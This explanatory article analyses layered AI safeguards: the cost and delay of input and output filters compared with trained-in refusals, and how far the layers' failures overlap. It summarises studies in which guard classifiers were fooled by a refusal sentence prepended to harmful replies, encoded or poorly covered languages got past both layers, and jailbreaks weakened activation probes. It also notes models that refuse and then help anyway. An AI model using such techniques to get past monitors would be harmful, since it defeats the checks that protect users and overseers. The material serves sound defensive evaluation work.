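| Input filter runs alongside the model | 0.40 | 6.40 |
| Output filter checks the whole answer first | 6.60 | 6.60 |
| Output filter checks every 25 tokens before showing them | 0.95 | 6.45 |
| Output filter checks while the user reads | 0.40 | 6.40 |

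Running the input filter alongside the model adds no delay, because the verdict arrives before the first word. If a guard that reasons took 1 second, the software would have to hold the answer back until then, so the first words would appear at 1 second, compared with 1.4 seconds if the model waited for the verdict before starting. However, the service pays for some of the model's work on requests it then blocks. With an agent, the software also has to hold back any tool calls until the verdict arrives.

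An output filter that checks the whole answer before the user sees it adds only 0.2 seconds to the total time, but the user looks at an empty screen for over six seconds. Showing words immediately removes the wait, but if harmful content starts just after one check, the user can see about 27 tokens of it before the filter reacts. A compromise is to check 25 tokens at a time before showing them, which delays the start by about half a second. The filter then has less text to judge, which matters because an answer may look harmless until its later parts.

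Programs that need the complete answer anyway, such as one that files insurance claims overnight, are delayed by only the 0.2 seconds. If an agent calls the model 30 times in a row and filters check each prompt and each finished reply, the checks add 30 × (0.15 + 0.2) = 10.5 seconds to a task that would otherwise take 192 seconds, or about 5%.

Trained-in refusals add no separate check, so they add none of these delays. They can save time, because a short refusal takes less time to generate than a full answer.

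### What each layer costs

A deployer that adds a filter pays for it on every request, including the great majority that are harmless. In Artificial Analysis' November figures, "decision models", which are built to choose an answer rather than to chat, cost between $14 and $859 per million tasks. These prices are only a rough guide, because not all of the models are meant for safety filtering and longer texts cost more. At those rates, a service with 10 million requests a month would pay between $140 and $8,590 a month to check each request once.

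A filter rarely pays for itself by blocking requests before they reach the main model. If a call to the main model costs one cent and the filter blocks one request in 1,000, it saves $10 per million requests, which is less than the price of even the cheapest decision model.

A cascade like Anthropic's can reduce the cost, but it starts with a probe that reads the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model can't access. A business that runs an open-weight model can access them, but it has to train its own probe for each model.

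Trained-in refusals cost nothing per request beyond the tokens in the reply, but changing them means paying to retrain and retest the model. Customers of a hosted model usually can't retrain it, so they have to rely on their instructions to the model or on a filter.

For a business that can retrain its model, the comparison depends on how often its policy changes. Over a year with N requests and k policy changes, the filter costs

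N × c + k × u

where c is the price of checking one request and u is the cost of updating the filter. The trained-in refusals cost k × t, where t is the cost of retraining and testing the model. Suppose a service has 120 million requests a year, a filter costs $100 per million, an update to it costs $5,000 and retraining the model costs $50,000. With no policy changes, the filter costs $12,000 and the refusals cost nothing more. With one change, the filter costs $17,000 and the refusals cost $50,000. A service with ten times the traffic would need about three changes a year before the filter became cheaper.

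The formula assumes that the two layers stop the same requests, which they often don't. It also leaves out the cost of false positives, which can be larger than the price of the filter. In this example, the filter costs $1,000 a month. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the service's 10 million monthly requests, or 100,000 requests, at a cost of only five cents each in lost sales or support time, those errors would cost the business $5,000 a month.

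## Whether the two layers fail on the same inputs

The cost comparison assumed that an external filter and a trained-in refusal stop the same harmful requests. If they always did, a company would gain no safety by running both, because a second layer helps only when it catches requests that the first one misses.

### How overlap changes the result

Suppose a model on its own would answer a share a of harmful requests, and a filter on its own would let through a share b. The share that gets past both is

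ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the result if the layers miss requests independently. The second is the extra share that gets through because they tend to miss the same ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to AI safeguards and stress that it holds only if both layers judge the same input.

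If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, ab is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation r | Requests that get past both layers | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The second layer catches 90% of harmful requests on its own, but if its failures correlate with the first layer's at r = 0.5, it catches fewer than half of the harmful requests that the first layer misses.

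The correlation (r) can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If one misses 5% and the other 20%, at most 5% of requests can get past both, and r can't exceed about 0.46. A low r may therefore reflect only a large difference in miss rates.

With more layers, the chance that all of them fail depends even more on how much their failures overlap. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also compared seven AI safety techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the conditions in which they fail. The seven are training and design methods, not external filters, so this doesn't settle whether filters and trained refusals fail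 on the same inputs.

However, one of their practical points does apply to filters. A less reliable safeguard can add more protection than a more reliable one if it fails on different requests from the model. Suppose a model misses 10% of harmful requests. If a filter also misses 10%, and its misses correlate with the model's at r = 0.5, both layers miss 5.5% of harmful requests. If a filter misses 30% but fails independently of the model, both miss only 3%.

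Overlap has the opposite effect on harmless requests, because the system refuses a request if either layer does. If each layer wrongly refuses 5%, the system wrongly refuses 9.75% when the errors are independent but only 5% when they coincide. Ideally, the layers would miss different harmful requests but wrongly refuse the same harmless ones. Testing layers separately can also underestimate how often the combined system refuses harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, the system refused 83% of harmless requests, whereas the results for each safeguard alone had implied 60%.

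### Where shared misses come from

Most guard models start as general-purpose language models, so a guard may have learned from much of the same text as the model it protects. The two may also come from the same model family.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

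These figures can't serve as r in the formula. They cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models fail together, and the questions weren't about safety. But the study also used models to grade other models, and the graders overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. An output filter from the same family as the model it checks could make a similar error.

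A safety filter bought from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write and test software, points out that developers train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models and evaluate on the same tests. It cites a study in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as independent failures would have allowed. It recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures directly, and again after every model update.

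Two layers can also fail together because some requests are hard for both, even if the layers share nothing internally. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are in English and 10% are in a language that neither developer covered well. Each layer misses 2% of the English requests and 82% of the others, and within each language the misses are independent. Each layer then misses 10% overall. The share that gets past both is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, which corresponds to r = 0.64. An attacker who wrote only in the second language would get past both layers 67% of the time.

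The multilingual tests described earlier found weaknesses in both layers, but mostly on different prompts, so they can't show how much the misses overlap. With persuasive framing, the models' median refusal rate was 5% and Llama Guard 3's flag rate was 11%. If both rates applied to the same requests, at least 84% would pass both layers, even if no request was both refused and flagged.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate the difficulty of a request from the weaknesses that safeguards share. They used a program to search for a successful attack on each of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. They then measured whether the same harmful requests succeeded against different safeguards. The average correlation was 0.585, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. It fell to 0.171 after they accounted for how readily the unprotected model answered each request.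 Neither figure is the r in the formula, because the program used different wording against each safeguard, but the drop suggests that the difficulty of the request explained most of the overlap on Vicuna. It explained much less on Llama 2, the second model they tested.

### Guards that trust refusal wording

Training data can create a more specific link between the layers. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two datasets used to train guards that check replies. Developers of such datasets often get the safe replies from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful replies from models without that training. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". In the other dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard can do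 well on these examples by treating refusal wording as evidence that a reply is safe.

To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful replies and left the harmful content in place. They tried three refusals and three control sentences that didn't refuse anything. The table shows the percentage of 282 harmful replies for which at least one added sentence changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

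| Guard model | Training data | Refusal added | Control sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B (Nvidia) | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B (Nvidia) | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard's figure rose to 59% on a second test set, where the refusal came at the end of the reply. On the first set, Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B were much less affected than WildGuard, at about 6% each, but the smallest Llama Guard 3 model reached 18%.

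Aegis2 contains 5,200 additional safe replies that do more than refuse, such as by explaining the harm or offering a safer alternative. Refusal sentences had hardly more effect than control sentences on the two guards trained with these replies, so more varied safe replies seem to largely remove the shortcut. But the guards being compared also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues didn't retrain one guard with and without the extra replies. They did reduce the average rate of changed verdicts in seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining, by switching off a small share of the guards' internal components. This had little effect on ordinary accuracy.

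When an output filter relies on refusal wording to judge a reply safe, its failures overlap with the model's. Models sometimes decline a request and then help anyway, as InternVL3 did with some of the encoded requests, and such a filter is especially likely to pass those replies.

### Testing for overlap with refusal counts

An evaluator can use a conditional refusal test to check whether the two layers miss the same requests. The evaluator runs the model without the filter on a set of harmful requests and records how often it refuses, then calculates the same rate for only the requests that the filter passes. If the layers miss requests independently, the two rates should be about equal. If the model refuses a smaller share of the passed requests, the filter tends to miss the same requests as the model. If each layer misses 10% of the requests and the correlation between their misses is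 r = 0.5, the model would refuse 90% of all the requests but only 45% of those that the filter passed.

For encoded text, Zhang and colleagues report how often InternVL3 refused the requests that WildGuard passed: 34 of 72 programming requests (47%) and 44 of 70 logic requests (63%). This test also needs InternVL3's refusal rate on all 100 requests of each kind without a guard, which they don't report. Without a guard, InternVL3 refused 96 of 100 unencoded requests, but comparing against that figure would mix the effect of the encoding with the effect of overlap between the two layers' failures.

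The paper's appendix gives the rate of harmful answers without a guard, which allows a similar test. If the two layers tend to fail on the same requests, harmful answers should be more common among the requests that WildGuard let through than among all requests. The table shows both rates in percent, for the original runs and for a repeat of the whole experiment.

| Model and encoding | Original: all requests | Original: passed requests | Repeat: all requests | Repeat: passed requests |
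|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, programming | 57 | 67 | 61 | 63 |
| InternVL3, logic | 39 | 36 | 40 | 31 |
| Pixtral, programming | 60 | 61 | 59 | 63 |
| Pixtral, logic | 51 | 44 | 53 | 35 |

The results show no consistent sign that the two layers fail on the same inputs. Across the four rows, the rates for all requests and for passed requests were both 52% in the original runs, and were 53% and 48% respectively in the repeat. Among logic requests, WildGuard tended to block those that the models would otherwise have answered harmfully. This may be because a rewrite that preserves more of the original request gives the guard more to detect and the model more to answer.

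The evidence is limited because the rates with and without the guard come from separate runs, and the models' replies vary between runs. Differences of several points could be due to chance. A better test would record both layers' decisions on every request, including those the filter blocks.

The test also keeps the encoding the same, so it leaves out any overlap that the encoding itself causes. When the same 100 requests were in plain text, WildGuard blocked all of them, and InternVL3 without a guard answered 5 harmfully. Across the 100 plain requests and the 100 programming requests combined, WildGuard missed 36% and InternVL3 alone answered 31% harmfully. If the misses were independent, 11% would get through both layers, but 24% did in the original runs. Because the disguise weakens both layers, their failures can overlap across a mixture of requests even when they are independent within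 one kind of disguise.

### Filters that use different information

The best evidence that safeguards can fail separately comes from checks on AI agents. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested software that decides whether an agent may take a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The main comparison included four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in text. The test contained 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

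Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to r = 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% that independence would predict. Using judges from different companies brought no clear benefit. A model trained to refuse and a guard model are probably more like two judges than like a judge and a set of rules, since both are language models that interpret the request.

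Yang doesn't claim that the rules and the judges are independent. Only seven actions got past both the rules and that judge, too few to rule out some correlation. The rules' developers had also tuned them on some of the test actions. On a separate set of 87 actions, mostly from areas the rules weren't designed for, the rules missed 53%.

Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A filter's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Low correlation between the filter's misses and the model's is also a poor guide, because a text-only guard that passes every harmful picture has misses that don't vary with the model's, yet it adds no protection.

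Two filters can fail on the same examples even when they check different text. OpenAI's prompt and reply checks for GPT-5.6 seem to miss many of the same examples, with an implied correlation of about 0.4 in biology and 0.8 in cybersecurity. Anthropic had more success combining a probe with an external classifier.

A probe may still share weaknesses with the model's own refusals because both depend on the same activations. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with a fixed jailbreak that they didn't adapt to any safeguard. Without safeguards, the jailbreak raised Vicuna's rate of harmful answers from 7% to 32%. It also reduced the share of requests that a probe caught on Vicuna from 89% to 22%, while a separate guard model caught 98% with or without the jailbreak. On Llama 2, the jailbreak barely affected the probe, so the shared weakness depends on the model. In this test, the guard was the more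 reliable backup when the model failed to refuse.

These results also depend on the attacker. Yang's actions came from a fixed collection, and nobody adapted them to the checks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one search program's attacks succeeded against the guard model 3% of the time, while another's succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Because attackers can reuse whatever gets past both layers, the average overlap on a test set may greatly understate how often both layers fail under attack. Operators can use that average to choose between filters, but they need to attack the combined system to measure how well it resists.
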